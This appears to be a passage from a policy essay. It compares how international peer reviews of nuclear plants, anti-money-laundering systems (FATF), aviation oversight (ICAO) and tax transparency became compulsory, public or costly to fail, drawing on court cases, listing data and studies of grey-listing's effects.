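An American lawsuit came close to testing whether secrecy keeps plant staff candid. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for reports that INPO had written about incidents at nuclear plants. The reports were separate from INPO's graded evaluations of whole plants but relied on similar interviews with staff. INPO had shared them with the NRC since 1982 on condition that the agency did not pass them on. The group used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, with some exemptions. The NRC refused the request, citing the exemption for confidential commercial information.

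Under a 1974 precedent, commercial information supplied to the government was confidential only if releasing it would harm the supplier's competitive position or make it harder for the government to obtain information in future. The NRC conceded that it could compel plants to hand over the reports, so it had to show that the reports would get worse if the public could read them.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), a D.C. Circuit panel found no evidence that staff would be less candid with INPO if its reports became public. Nobody disputed that INPO would keep writing them with the same care. The reports already went to every American nuclear utility, some foreign ones, an insurer and various suppliers. Staff spoke to INPO even though their employers and federal regulators would review their comments. No working-level employee had testified about the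 importance of confidentiality, and it was unclear whether the staff knew who could read the reports. The only support for the claim came from NRC and INPO officials, and the judges dismissed it as "self-interested speculations".

The NRC and INPO argued that staff were comfortable speculating among fellow professionals, who would understand them, but might not want to embarrass colleagues in public. The reports named no sources, but an INPO executive testified that an informed reader could sometimes work out who was involved. The panel did not conclude that publication would be harmless. It sent the case back to the lower court and suggested asking the employees.

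The case ended before anyone did so. The full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear it and withdrew the panel's decision. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), it ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four, holding that information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the supplier would not customarily make it public. INPO's reports met that test whether or not secrecy improved them. The majority reasoned that the government needs a continuing supply of voluntary information, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the dissent.

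In 2019, in a case about food-stamp sales at individual shops, the Supreme Court replaced the test for whether commercial information is confidential. It ruled by six votes to three that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy (SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). The Court left open whether the government's assurance is essential. The test no longer depends on whether publication would make anyone less candid. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the Court saw no good reason to define "confidential" differently for voluntary and compulsory information. A company's compulsory reports can therefore now qualify on the same terms as voluntary ones. INPO's reports would very probably pass the new test, since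 INPO limited their circulation and the NRC had promised not to release them.

### Whether publication makes reviews blander

Wahlström and colleagues thought that making results public often made IAEA reports diplomatic, but they did not compare open and closed reviews of the same plant. They also mention public reviews that don't fit this pattern. Ontario Hydro posted on its website the full text of the 1990s review that led it to shut several plants. After a safety incident at Barsebäck in 1992, outsiders led two reviews of Sweden's major nuclear utilities, and those reports also became public.

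The IAEA has also reported harsh findings. In February 2012, the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all its alternating-current power for 12 minutes, and the station manager hid this from the regulator and the company's headquarters. In a survey of the plant's staff three months later, only 23.2% gave a positive answer on whether safety was the overriding priority, according to an IAEA report quoted in Felgate's 2012 lecture. Outside nuclear power, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, publishes critical evaluations of its own members' defences against money laundering.

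These examples show that a public review can be severe, but they don't show how public reviews turn out on average, because a host may allow publication after it has already decided to act, or when a scandal leaves it little choice. Kori also shows that people can fear more than publicity. The manager hid the blackout from his own company, and a promise to keep findings from the public would not have removed the risk of losing his job.

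WANO's members shared 2,352 reports of incidents and other operating experience with one another in 2014, 39% more than the year before. Regaldo said in 2013 that there were no longer any "silent units" that never reported an event. This suggests that a confidential system can get people to admit more. But WANO was also demanding more of its members after Fukushima, and nobody knows how many reports an open system would have collected.

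The IAEA and WANO could largely settle whether secrecy makes reports more candid, because they have reviewed many of the same plants and staff in an OSART mission have to assume that the public may read the report. They could check whether WANO's reviewers recorded serious faults that an OSART team at the same plant left out, allowing for the time between visits and for WANO's more demanding standards. Outsiders cannot make this comparison while WANO's reports are secret.

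For now, secrecy is easier to justify for opinions and admissions than for facts. The 1991 panel noted that INPO's reports contained essentially the same objective data as the incident reports that plants had to file with the NRC within 30 days. INPO added candid analysis by people who had not written the official account. A host could therefore publish measurements, dates and equipment failures without disclosing what individual staff told the reviewers.

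### Between secret and public

Publishing a summary is the easiest compromise, but a summary can leave out almost everything a rival wants to know. WANO's 2014 report described the follow-up to the review of its own offices in a few sentences. The follow-up team had found great progress on most of the problems, while some needed "additional focus". The report did not identify the problems or state how many remained.

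A summary is more useful if the host and reviewers agree on its contents before the review begins, and the reviewers write it. The reviewers could commit to listing the areas they examined, any areas they were refused access to, the number of serious findings, and the number still unresolved at the follow-up. The host could not then drop a figure because it turned out badly. The rival would still have to trust the reviewers' judgement of which findings were serious.

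In a redacted report, the host blacks out sensitive passages and publishes the rest. The rival can at least see where something is missing, and might worry about a gap in the chapter on emergency power but not about a missing name. If the host chooses what to black out, it can hide a fault by claiming that publishing it would harm security. An independent editor who gives a reason for each cut would make that harder. Redaction works badly for nuclear security missions, because the sensitive details are the findings. It could work better for some AI tests, where testers might withhold the prompts that made a model help with a cyberattack but publish how many attempts they needed.

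Some reviewers share the full report with a closed group. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, for example, makes its reviews of radiation protection policy available to all members of the responsible committee if the host agrees (Lazo (2011), in *NEA international peer reviews of post-accident protection policy*). This helps a rival only if it belongs to the group. Outsiders have to rely on those readers to object if something is wrong, and regular readers may become too trusting. In 1991 GAO looked into a concern that the NRC might be treating INPO's work as a substitute for its own oversight.

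A rival would learn most if it could choose its own reader. This person could read the whole report on the host's premises, without taking copies, and would then answer an agreed question for the rival, such as whether the reviewers found any serious fault that remains uncorrected. Kydd's work on biased mediators suggests that the rival would believe this reader because the reader shares its fears and has no wish to flatter the host.

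Even an honest reader can only relay what the reviewers wrote, so if the host had steered the review, confirmation that the report was favourable would change the rival's belief only slightly. The host might also prepare a second, more favourable version for the reader, so the reader should receive the report directly from the reviewers and be able to question them. Staff may be warier of a reader sent by a hostile government than of a journalist. Removing their names would help, as long as the reader could not work out who had said what.

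## How FATF's peer reviews came to carry penalties

A country that does badly in a review by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can end up on a public list, and foreign banks may then become more cautious about handling its money. FATF is based in Paris and sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 as a temporary group to study drug money. It now has about 40 members, and regional sister bodies extend its network to more than 200 jurisdictions. It still cannot fine a government or order a bank to close an account.

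### The steps of a mutual evaluation

FATF calls its peer review a mutual evaluation. Under the procedures that FATF (2022) drew up for the current round, assessors judge whether a country has the necessary laws and institutions (technical compliance) and whether its system works (effectiveness). They rate technical compliance on each of FATF's 40 Recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant, and effectiveness on 11 outcomes, from high to low. A country that requires its banks to report suspicious payments could score well on technical compliance. If the banks file few reports and the police ignore them, it should score badly on effectiveness.

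Members don't choose whether to undergo an evaluation. The plenary, the regular meeting of all members, sets the order, mainly by the date of each country's last report. Ideally, a country's evaluations should be between 5 and 11 years apart. A country may volunteer for an earlier place, but the plenary must approve any change to the schedule.

FATF also places the burden of proof on the country, which has to demonstrate that it complies with the standards and that its system is effective. If the country misses its deadlines, the assessors can finish the report with the information they have, and FATF may publicise the delay. A country that stays silent about a weakness can therefore receive a bad rating, much as buyers in Grossman's model assume the worst about an unlabelled box.

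The assessors are specialists in law, finance and policing, mostly from other governments, with support from FATF's secretariat. They must disclose any conflict of interest. After studying the country's laws, they spend about two weeks there, interviewing ministries, police, prosecutors, banks and other businesses. The host government has to give them an office and make sure nobody bugs their meetings.

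The country comments on the drafts and meets the assessors face to face to narrow disagreements. Separate reviewers check that the ratings are consistent with FATF's standards and earlier decisions. Members then debate the main disputes at a plenary, which normally handles two or three reports. FATF publishes the final report but keeps the drafts, discussions and the country's submissions confidential. Officials who speak to the assessors therefore get some of the privacy that WANO gives plant staff, but outsiders can read the assessors' conclusions.

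### From a bad report to a public list

Each country receives key actions to complete. Under FATF (2022), countries have three years to deal with their deficiencies, after which FATF may raise its concerns publicly. Countries with the worst results go to the International Co-operation Review Group and usually have a year to make progress before any listing. Regional subgroups called joint groups study what each country has done and make recommendations to the review group, and the plenary makes the final decision.

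If the country has not done enough but its government commits to an action plan, FATF puts it on the grey list. The blacklist is for countries that have serious weaknesses and either pose a greater risk or do not cooperate. The table shows both lists after the October 2026 plenary. It combines FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), which listed 22 countries and territories in June, with the later changes reported in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

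| List | Who is on it | What FATF asks other countries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | 18 of the 22 places named in June, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam | Take the weaknesses into account, with no formal restrictions on payments |
| Blacklist without countermeasures | Burma | Make stricter checks on business with the country |
| Blacklist with countermeasures | Iran and North Korea | Make stricter checks and impose countermeasures |

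To leave the grey list, a country must complete its action plan and then host another visit, in which reviewers confirm that the reforms are working. FATF removed Algeria and Namibia in June after such visits (FATF, 2026). In October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, but warned Vietnam about its slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). A listed country can put off a progress report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did before the June meeting, but it stays on the list in the meantime.

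### How the penalties arrived

FATF issued its first Recommendations in 1990. Members reported on their own progress in questionnaires and began to evaluate one another, much as the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety do. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020), the best short history of what followed, notes that early members could not agree even on a "white list" of countries with strong systems. The nearest thing to a penalty was a Recommendation that banks take special care with countries that fell short.

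FATF first put real pressure on its own members. In 1996 it warned banks about doing business with Turkey, which had no law against money laundering, and Turkey passed one that year. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts, which Austria then agreed to abolish. Case-Ruchala and Nance regard these as exceptions in an organisation its members had not designed for enforcement.

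FATF issued its first public list in June 2000. It examined countries outside its membership, without waiting for an invitation, and named 23 "non-cooperative countries and territories" over two years. Many were small offshore centres, but the first list also included Israel and Russia. Russia came off it in 2002 and joined FATF the following year. By 2006 FATF had removed every name. It then suspended the process, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank had strongly criticised. Case-Ruchala and Nance describe the results as mixed, because some listed countries complied fully, some partly and some not at all.

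In 2007 the new review group began to use mutual evaluation reports to decide which countries to pursue. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, later asked FATF to start publicly listing countries again. In early 2010 FATF named eight countries with the most severe problems and 20 more with weaknesses to correct, according to *FATF Blacklist May Be Weakened By What It Doesn’t Include, Say Consultants*. An evaluation written to advise a government could now also lead to penalties against it.

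The present round began in 2024. FATF plans to finish it in six years, whereas earlier rounds took about ten. It adopted the first two reports in October 2025, three more in February 2026 (Austria, Italy and Singapore), and another two in June (Canada and Turkey). It also added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list at the June meeting.

### Whether banks act on the lists

FATF leaves most of the punishment to banks and investors. A New York bank that handles payments for a bank in a grey-listed country may have to spend more on checks, and might decide that the business is no longer worth keeping. Some governments also add their own rules. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes a separate EU process for identifying high-risk countries, and EU banks have to make extra checks on dealings with those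 countries.

Julia Morse, a political scientist, calls this market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse found that banks moved resources away from listed countries and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. According to UCLA's summary of Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, banks in a listed country press their government for reform when foreign banks cut their lending.

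Case-Ruchala and Nance reran Morse's analysis of international bank deposits and debt between 2010 and 2015. The original analysis covered only ten of the 47 countries that FATF had listed in that period, because the other 37 lacked data on inflation, interest rates or other control variables. When Case-Ruchala and Nance dropped those variables and included all 47 countries, the effect of listing was no longer statistically significant. They also found no effect on foreign holdings of shares and bonds. Their comparison is a weaker test of cause and effect without the controls, but it shows that Morse's estimate depended heavily on which countries were in the sample.

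The largest estimate comes from an IMF working paper. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. The difficulty is that a country might lose investment for many other reasons, such as a fall in its credit rating or higher American interest rates. They therefore assembled 2,842 possible control variables and used a statistical method called double-selection lasso to choose among them. It works in three steps:

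1. Find the variables that best predict capital inflows.
2. Find the variables that best predict grey-listing.
3. Estimate the effect of grey-listing while holding both sets of variables constant.

Inflows fell by an estimated 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or about $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter. Foreign direct investment, investment in shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell.

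The interval describes uncertainty about the average, and the effect on a single country could lie well outside it. Grey-listing episodes made up only about 0.7% of the observations. The estimate covers the period from three quarters before each announcement to three quarters after it, so it includes losses that came before the listing. With a window of one quarter on either side, the fall was 4.8%. Investors may have foreseen the listing, but they may also have been reacting to the same weak government that worried FATF.

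Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to isolate the effect of the announcement itself by comparing flows just before and just after publication. They found that inflows dropped by 1.2% to 1.4% of quarterly GDP. Over a longer period the fall was 1.3% to 2.6%, or roughly $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the country in the example. After FATF removed a country from the list, the country recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. These estimates are smaller than Kida and Paetzold's partly because they deliberately exclude adjustments that banks made during the evaluation.

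Kida and Paetzold report a similar result from a study of international payment messages by Collin, Cook and Soramaki. It found that the number of payments sent to countries fell by 7% to 10% after grey-listing, but that payments sent from them did not change consistently. Taken together, the evidence suggests that grey-listing does reduce incoming money by a moderate amount, though estimates of the size vary widely. Some studies may find so little effect because banks can buy risk profiles of individual customers from commercial screening firms, which give them better information than a list of countries.

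The threat can still change a government's behaviour if ministers overestimate the loss. It may even work best where researchers can't observe it, because countries with the most to lose have good reason to pass the required laws early and avoid the list. But more laws do not necessarily mean less crime. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept or confiscate between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. Those estimates exclude any crime the rules deter, which nobody has measured well.

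### What the penalties cost

Governments have a strong reason to argue about ratings that can put them on a list. In the previous round, a country could be referred to the review group if 20 or more of its technical compliance ratings were in the bottom two grades. A country with exactly 20 could avoid referral on that ground by persuading the assessors to lift one rating out of those grades. Countries can argue their case over the drafts, at the face-to-face meeting and at the plenary. Some of this bargaining corrects mistakes, but the published report doesn't show how much. An OSART host may also want a gentler report, but it has much less to lose from a harsh one.

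Governments may also pass laws they do not intend to enforce. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while doing real economic damage. FATF began to rate effectiveness in its previous round partly to deal with this problem. Assessors can check a law by reading it, but they need cases, statistics and judgement to decide whether it works. Effectiveness ratings are therefore harder to fake than ratings of the law itself, but easier to dispute.

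Charities have suffered from some of these laws. FATF asks governments to protect non-profit groups from abuse by terrorist financiers, which can give a government an excuse to control its critics. In December 2020, a year after a critical evaluation, Turkey passed a law on the financing of weapons of mass destruction that also allowed the interior minister to suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. FATF still grey-listed Turkey in 2021. ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, surveyed civil society groups from Central Europe to Central Asia and collected cases involving foreign-agent laws and repression across borders. Such a survey can show that these abuses happen, but not how often FATF's standards cause them, because a government that wants to silence charities may find another excuse. In 2023 FATF revised its standard to ask for measures aimed only at groups at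 real risk.

Listing harms poor countries more than rich ones. They have fewer investigators and accountants to carry out an action plan, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. The grey list of June 2026 included Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen. FATF has changed its rules to focus on countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system. Since 2024 it has normally exempted the least developed countries from active review unless it considers the risk from them significant.

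Critics also accuse FATF of favouring rich countries. Afronomicslaw, a site on international economic law and Africa, points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan are major suppliers of financial secrecy and that FATF has listed none of them. No G7 country has been on the lists either. Political bias could explain this, but rich countries can also afford better regulators, and a ranking of financial secrecy does not measure the same things as a FATF evaluation. FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, as well as the United Arab Emirates, a wealthy financial centre. Membership and wealth therefore do not fully protect a country from being listed, although governments tend to be gentler with their friends in peer reviews.

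### Whether rivals believe the results

The cases of Russia and Pakistan test whether hostile governments accept FATF's judgements. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of its invasion of Ukraine, not because of any new finding about its banks or prosecutors. FATF's last evaluation of Russia, published in 2019, had been fairly favourable. Ukraine also repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but FATF did not, and after the October 2026 plenary Russia was on neither its blacklist nor its grey list.

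One explanation for Russia's absence from the blacklist is that members wanted to keep the lists for failures of financial control, not to punish a war. Another is that Russia's friends would not agree to a listing, which was enough to block it because FATF works by consensus. A rival cannot tell from the outcome which explanation is right. If Russia would have stayed off the blacklist whether or not its controls were sound, Ukraine should infer nothing from that outcome about how Russia handles illicit money.

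Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. The United States and several European countries had proposed the listing because money was reaching militant groups. Some of these groups had attacked India, which supported the listing. India also co-chaired the joint group that monitored Pakistan. In 2019 Pakistan asked FATF to replace India as co-chair, arguing that it could not be impartial. In 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of the ruling party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan called this proof that India had politicised FATF.

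Yet Pakistan acted on the findings. It passed new laws, and in 2020 a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. FATF removed Pakistan from the list after an on-site visit confirmed that it had completed all 34 items in two action plans. India's foreign ministry acknowledged that FATF's scrutiny had forced Pakistan to act against well-known terrorists, but insisted that Pakistan still had to show lasting results. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India pressed for Pakistan's return to the grey list.

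India believed FATF's criticism of Pakistan much more readily than its approval. Prejudice could explain this, but so could the arithmetic of the earlier worked example, in which a bad report shifts a suspicious reader's beliefs far more than a good one does. Completing an action plan is also limited evidence about what India most wanted to know. Assessors can confirm that Pakistan prosecuted certain financiers and froze certain accounts, but they are much less likely to discover whether an intelligence service is secretly paying a militant group in cash.

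India's seat in the joint group let it follow the evidence through its own officials instead of relying on a published summary, an advantage that readers of an OSART report lack. Members of these groups are supposed to act as independent experts, but FATF's rules allow them to tell their own governments how a country is progressing. India's seat also gave Pakistan a reason to dismiss the result, since a reviewer whose loyalties reassure one side may be unacceptable to the other. In this case, FATF kept India in the group.

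### Why the penalty needed other changes first

Evaluation is now a condition of membership in FATF and its regional bodies, so a government that wants a say in the rules must accept review. It can resign, but foreign banks would probably notice. If countries could have declined evaluation, those with the weakest controls would have done so, and a blacklist would have had little effect.

In the 1990s FATF published only summaries of its evaluations, so a bank would have had to take a warning on trust. Now a bank can read the full report behind a listing and decide whether the weaknesses affect its own business. A foreign government can also compare the ratings with the evidence for them, and look for countries that received better ratings on similar facts.

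Banks then added a penalty that reviewers didn't have to impose themselves. A finance ministry may hesitate to punish an ally that will help evaluate it in three years, but a bank in Frankfurt has no such worry and will drop a customer if the checks cost more than the account earns. Friendly governments can still soften a rating or oppose a listing, but once FATF has published either, they can't easily stop private companies from reacting.

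These changes overlapped for two decades, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They did more to make evaluation unavoidable than to make it thorough. Assessors still depend heavily on documents and witnesses that the government provides, and they have no equivalent of the seals and measurements that nuclear inspectors use to check a state's records.

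## Other reviews that became compulsory, public or costly to fail

Aviation safety reviews began gently, as FATF's did, and became compulsory within four years. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for civil flying, but each government licenses its own pilots and inspects its own airlines. Passengers on a foreign airline therefore depend on a regulator that their own government does not control.

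### Aviation audits

In 1995 some governments complained that ICAO could not make sure others were doing this work. ICAO responded with voluntary assessments of pilot licensing, airline operations and aircraft airworthiness. Its teams carried out 67 in two years and found weak oversight around the world, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. National aviation chiefs discussed the results at a 1997 conference and recommended compulsory audits. ICAO's assembly agreed by consensus in 1998, and the audits began in January 1999. Warwick, who covered the assembly for Flight International, put the cost of auditing all 185 member states at $5 million over three years.

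Evidence from states that had volunteered persuaded governments that the others needed checking too. ICAO's account mentions no crash that forced the change. Some governments may also have supported it because they preferred ICAO's inspectors to American ones. Since 1992 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, has examined whether other countries oversee their airlines to ICAO's standards.

The compulsory audits gave the host much less control. Every state had to sign the same agreement with ICAO without changing it, whereas the host of an OSART mission negotiates the scope. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains that auditors record a finding whenever they cannot get enough evidence that a state complies. As in a FATF evaluation, a state that keeps quiet about a weakness can lose marks for doing so.

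At first ICAO gave other governments only a summary of each audit. Later it gave them the whole report, and in March 2006 aviation chiefs met in Montreal to decide what the public should see. Six African states, Panama and Cuba objected that publication could hurt their airlines or tourism. ICAO's president, Assad Kotaite, offered all states two years to improve before publication. FlightGlobal reported that states that had just spoken against publication supported it within half an hour, though many asked for help paying for the improvements. The World Bank and the European Commission then announced that they would support only states that agreed to disclosure. ICAO would also name any state that still refused in March 2008, according to Flight International.

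By mid-2008 every member had consented, but a state could choose to publish a one-page chart instead of a report averaging about 150 pages. Of the 76 states whose choice was known, 15 (20%) had opted for the full report (AeroSafety World, 2008). In the previous round of audits, 75 (46%) of the 162 states that allowed publication had released the fuller version. Britain, Australia and Sweden were among those that switched to the chart. The new rule brought in the most reluctant states, but many of the others published less than before. A rival government can learn more than the public because its officials can read the complete confidential report.

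In 2007 ICAO's members also called for a warning, the "significant safety concern", for faults that a state must fix immediately. Thailand received one after an audit in January 2015. Japan blocked new flights from Thailand, and South Korea considered doing the same, but existing flights continued, according to The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015). Cambodia, Singapore, Australia and China also took action against Thai charter airlines, and foreign authorities inspected Thai Airways more often (ch-aviation, *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand*). The FAA reassessed Thailand itself that July and then barred Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States (ch-aviation, *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2*). Thailand split its aviation department into three organisations, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017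 (Creedy, *Thailand expects aviation boost after removal of safety "red flag"*, 2017).

Other governments therefore treated the warning as a reason to restrict flights or make their own checks. They could do this easily because a foreign airline needs permission to land. The airlines suffered for their regulator's failings, which gave them a reason to press the Thai government for reform.

States have some room to delay even a compulsory audit. They had ten visits postponed between 2022 and 2024. In 2025, ICAO carried out 20 audits and other checks and recorded seven postponements, according to Peytchev, Weiss and colleagues (2026) in *USOAP Insight*. ICAO told its 2025 assembly that, at the end of 2024, states on average met about 68% of the requirements it checks, and six states had a total of nine unresolved safety concerns.

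### American reactors and their insurer

A poor grade from INPO can raise what a company pays to insure its reactors. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), belongs to the companies it covers and writes almost all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019). After a large loss, NEIL can stop paying distributions to its members and charge them an additional ten times their annual premium, according to a Business Wire release from the rating agency AM Best. A company that pays $5 million a year could then owe another $50 million because of an accident at another company's plant.

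The owners' shared liability for harm to the public is larger still. Federal law requires $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, and the total available after an accident is more than $16 billion (NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*). Reactor owners would have to contribute most of it. These arrangements make the shared fate that Rees described a financial one, so careful companies have a reason to want the weakest plants found and charged more.

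It is hard to tell how much the premiums change behaviour, because INPO's grades are private and outsiders can't match a plant's grade with its premium. But INPO wanted the insurer to see its harsh letter about Peach Bottom, which suggests that it saw insurance as a useful source of pressure.

The NRC also publicly grades reactors on a five-step scale. A reactor in the worst category must shut down until its owner has dealt with the problems. The American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* reported no reactors in the three worst categories. A company that ignores INPO therefore risks a higher premium at first, and later a public downgrade or the loss of its revenue, but a rival can see only the NRC's actions.

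### Tax transparency

Tax authorities often need bank or ownership records from another country to find out what a taxpayer owes. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, based at the OECD in Paris, reviews whether governments supply these records on request. Governments restructured it in 2009, after the financial crisis, with strong support from the G20. According to the OECD, it had soon published 70 reviews and made 446 recommendations, and at least 37 jurisdictions had changed their laws or proposed to.

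Global Forum reviewers check the law first and then how it works in practice. OECD's *About the Global Forum* describes four ratings, from compliant to non-compliant. Four jurisdictions, including Cyprus and Luxembourg, failed in an early set of reviews (International Tax Review's *Cyprus and Luxembourg fail compliance tests on information exchange, says OECD forum*). Luxembourg has never appeared on FATF's lists, so its peers in the Global Forum were willing to be tougher than its peers in FATF.

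The Global Forum also made it harder to avoid a bad rating by stalling. A jurisdiction whose laws still lacked critical elements two years after the first stage could receive the lowest rating without going through the second (OECD 2015). Staying outside the forum is not a sure way to avoid review either, because the forum's *Note on assessment criteria for Round 2 peer reviews* (2021) also covers reviews of non-members.

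The ratings matter because other governments use them to draw up lists. Knobel's *The G20 and the OECD disappoint again* describes the criteria the OECD proposed to the G20 in 2018. A jurisdiction had to meet two of three requirements, including a rating of at least "largely compliant". A "non-compliant" rating put it on the blacklist whatever else it had done. Knobel, a critic of the OECD's approach, thought these criteria too weak.

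Few jurisdictions now fail. By early 2025, according to RegFollower, reviewers had completed 126 second-round reviews and rated 89% of the jurisdictions compliant or largely compliant and only 1.5%, or about two, non-compliant. The threat of listing may have persuaded most governments to meet the standard, but it also gives them a reason to seek a better rating by easier means. In 2016, for example, the forum let jurisdictions with poor ratings apply for a fast-track review. The OECD called the process rigorous, but reviewers made no visit, and governments took the provisional ratings into account when they prepared their lists.

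### The attempt to make nuclear reviews compulsory

Russia and Switzerland proposed compulsory IAEA reviews soon after the Fukushima accident. China, India and the United States rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*.

The Swiss plan would have changed most of the terms that make OSART missions lenient. Switzerland (2011) wanted the IAEA to draw up the schedule, starting with the oldest plants, and eventually send an OSART team to every plant once a decade. The IAEA would publish the reports without their confidential details and set deadlines for carrying out the recommendations. If a plant did not carry them out, the agency's head would inform all member states.

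Ministers discussed similar ideas in Vienna that June. The IAEA's *Chairpersons’ Summaries* (2011) include a suggestion that the agency review one plant in ten over three years, perhaps choosing the plants at random. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's head, also called for random reviews (BBC's *Nuclear watchdog wants new safety checks after Fukushima*).

The agency then weakened its action plan over successive drafts, first dropping the 10% target and the random selection. An August draft committed countries to "periodically invite peer reviews", but the next one only "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews voluntarily (Reuters, *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*, 2011). Members approved the plan by consensus in September. Canada told the IAEA's Board that people would see it as a "timid response" (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan*, 2011). Germany, France, Switzerland,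 Singapore and Denmark were also disappointed, while the United States, India, China and Pakistan opposed any move towards compulsory inspections (Eco-Business, *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*). Russia supported the voluntary version despite its earlier proposal (Kimball, *'Too weak'*, 2011).

Encouraging countries to request OSART missions had little visible effect. In May 2013 Amano said that requests did not appear to have risen since the accident and that several countries had never made one (Dalton, *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*, 2013). In August 2013 Britain was still considering the business case for a mission, partly because WANO had recently reviewed its plants, according to the UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013).

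Switzerland and Russia had meanwhile proposed changes to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The parties referred both proposals to a working group, according to the IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012). In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a different amendment, about the design of plants rather than who reviewed them. It would have required new plants to prevent accidents and avoid long-term off-site contamination, and would have applied the same objectives to existing plants when their owners looked for improvements.

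The United States lobbied against the amendment, and Russia and Canada also signalled opposition (Dahl, *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*). Canada had wanted a stronger action plan in 2011, so a government could favour tougher reviews and still reject this amendment. Countries with old reactors feared having to close them or pay for major upgrades. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, acknowledged the fear of costs but thought the resistance was mainly political.

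The parties met in February 2015 and agreed to proceed by consensus, so a determined opponent could block the amendment. They adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration instead. In it, they called for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements at existing plants and committed to cover the declaration's principles in their national reports (IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015)). Even a successful amendment would have needed approval by three-quarters of the parties to take effect. ICAO's members, by contrast, had made their audits compulsory through an assembly resolution, without having to ratify a new treaty.

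### What makes a review harden

The table compares the four cases.

| Review | What prompted the push | Who could make a bad result costly | What penalties could attach to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audits | Weak oversight found by voluntary assessments | Governments that control landing rights, and aid donors | Scores and safety warnings | Compulsory and partly public |
| INPO evaluations | Three Mile Island | The industry's insurer, with the NRC behind it | A private grade | Costly to fail but secret |
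| Global Forum reviews | The financial crisis | Governments that draw up blacklists | A public rating | Hard to avoid, public and costly to fail |
| IAEA safety reviews | Fukushima | Nobody with a ready means | Individual findings with no overall mark | Still voluntary |

A disaster can start a campaign for tougher reviews, but Fukushima shows that it isn't enough to make them compulsory and public. After the accident, plant operators accepted more frequent confidential reviews by WANO, but governments would not accept compulsory reviews with published results.

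The ability to penalise failure seems to matter more. Japan can turn away a Thai aircraft and a bank can drop a foreign customer, but a country does not need its neighbours' permission to run a reactor. The neighbours would suffer from an accident but have nothing obvious to withhold beforehand. The European Union was an exception, because it could make reactor closures a condition of membership.

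Outsiders also need a result they can act on. The IAEA has detailed safety standards, but without an overall rating, an insurer or foreign government would have to judge for itself how serious a plant's findings were. ICAO, INPO, FATF and the Global Forum all reduce their findings to ratings or warnings, which lose detail but make it easy to attach a penalty.

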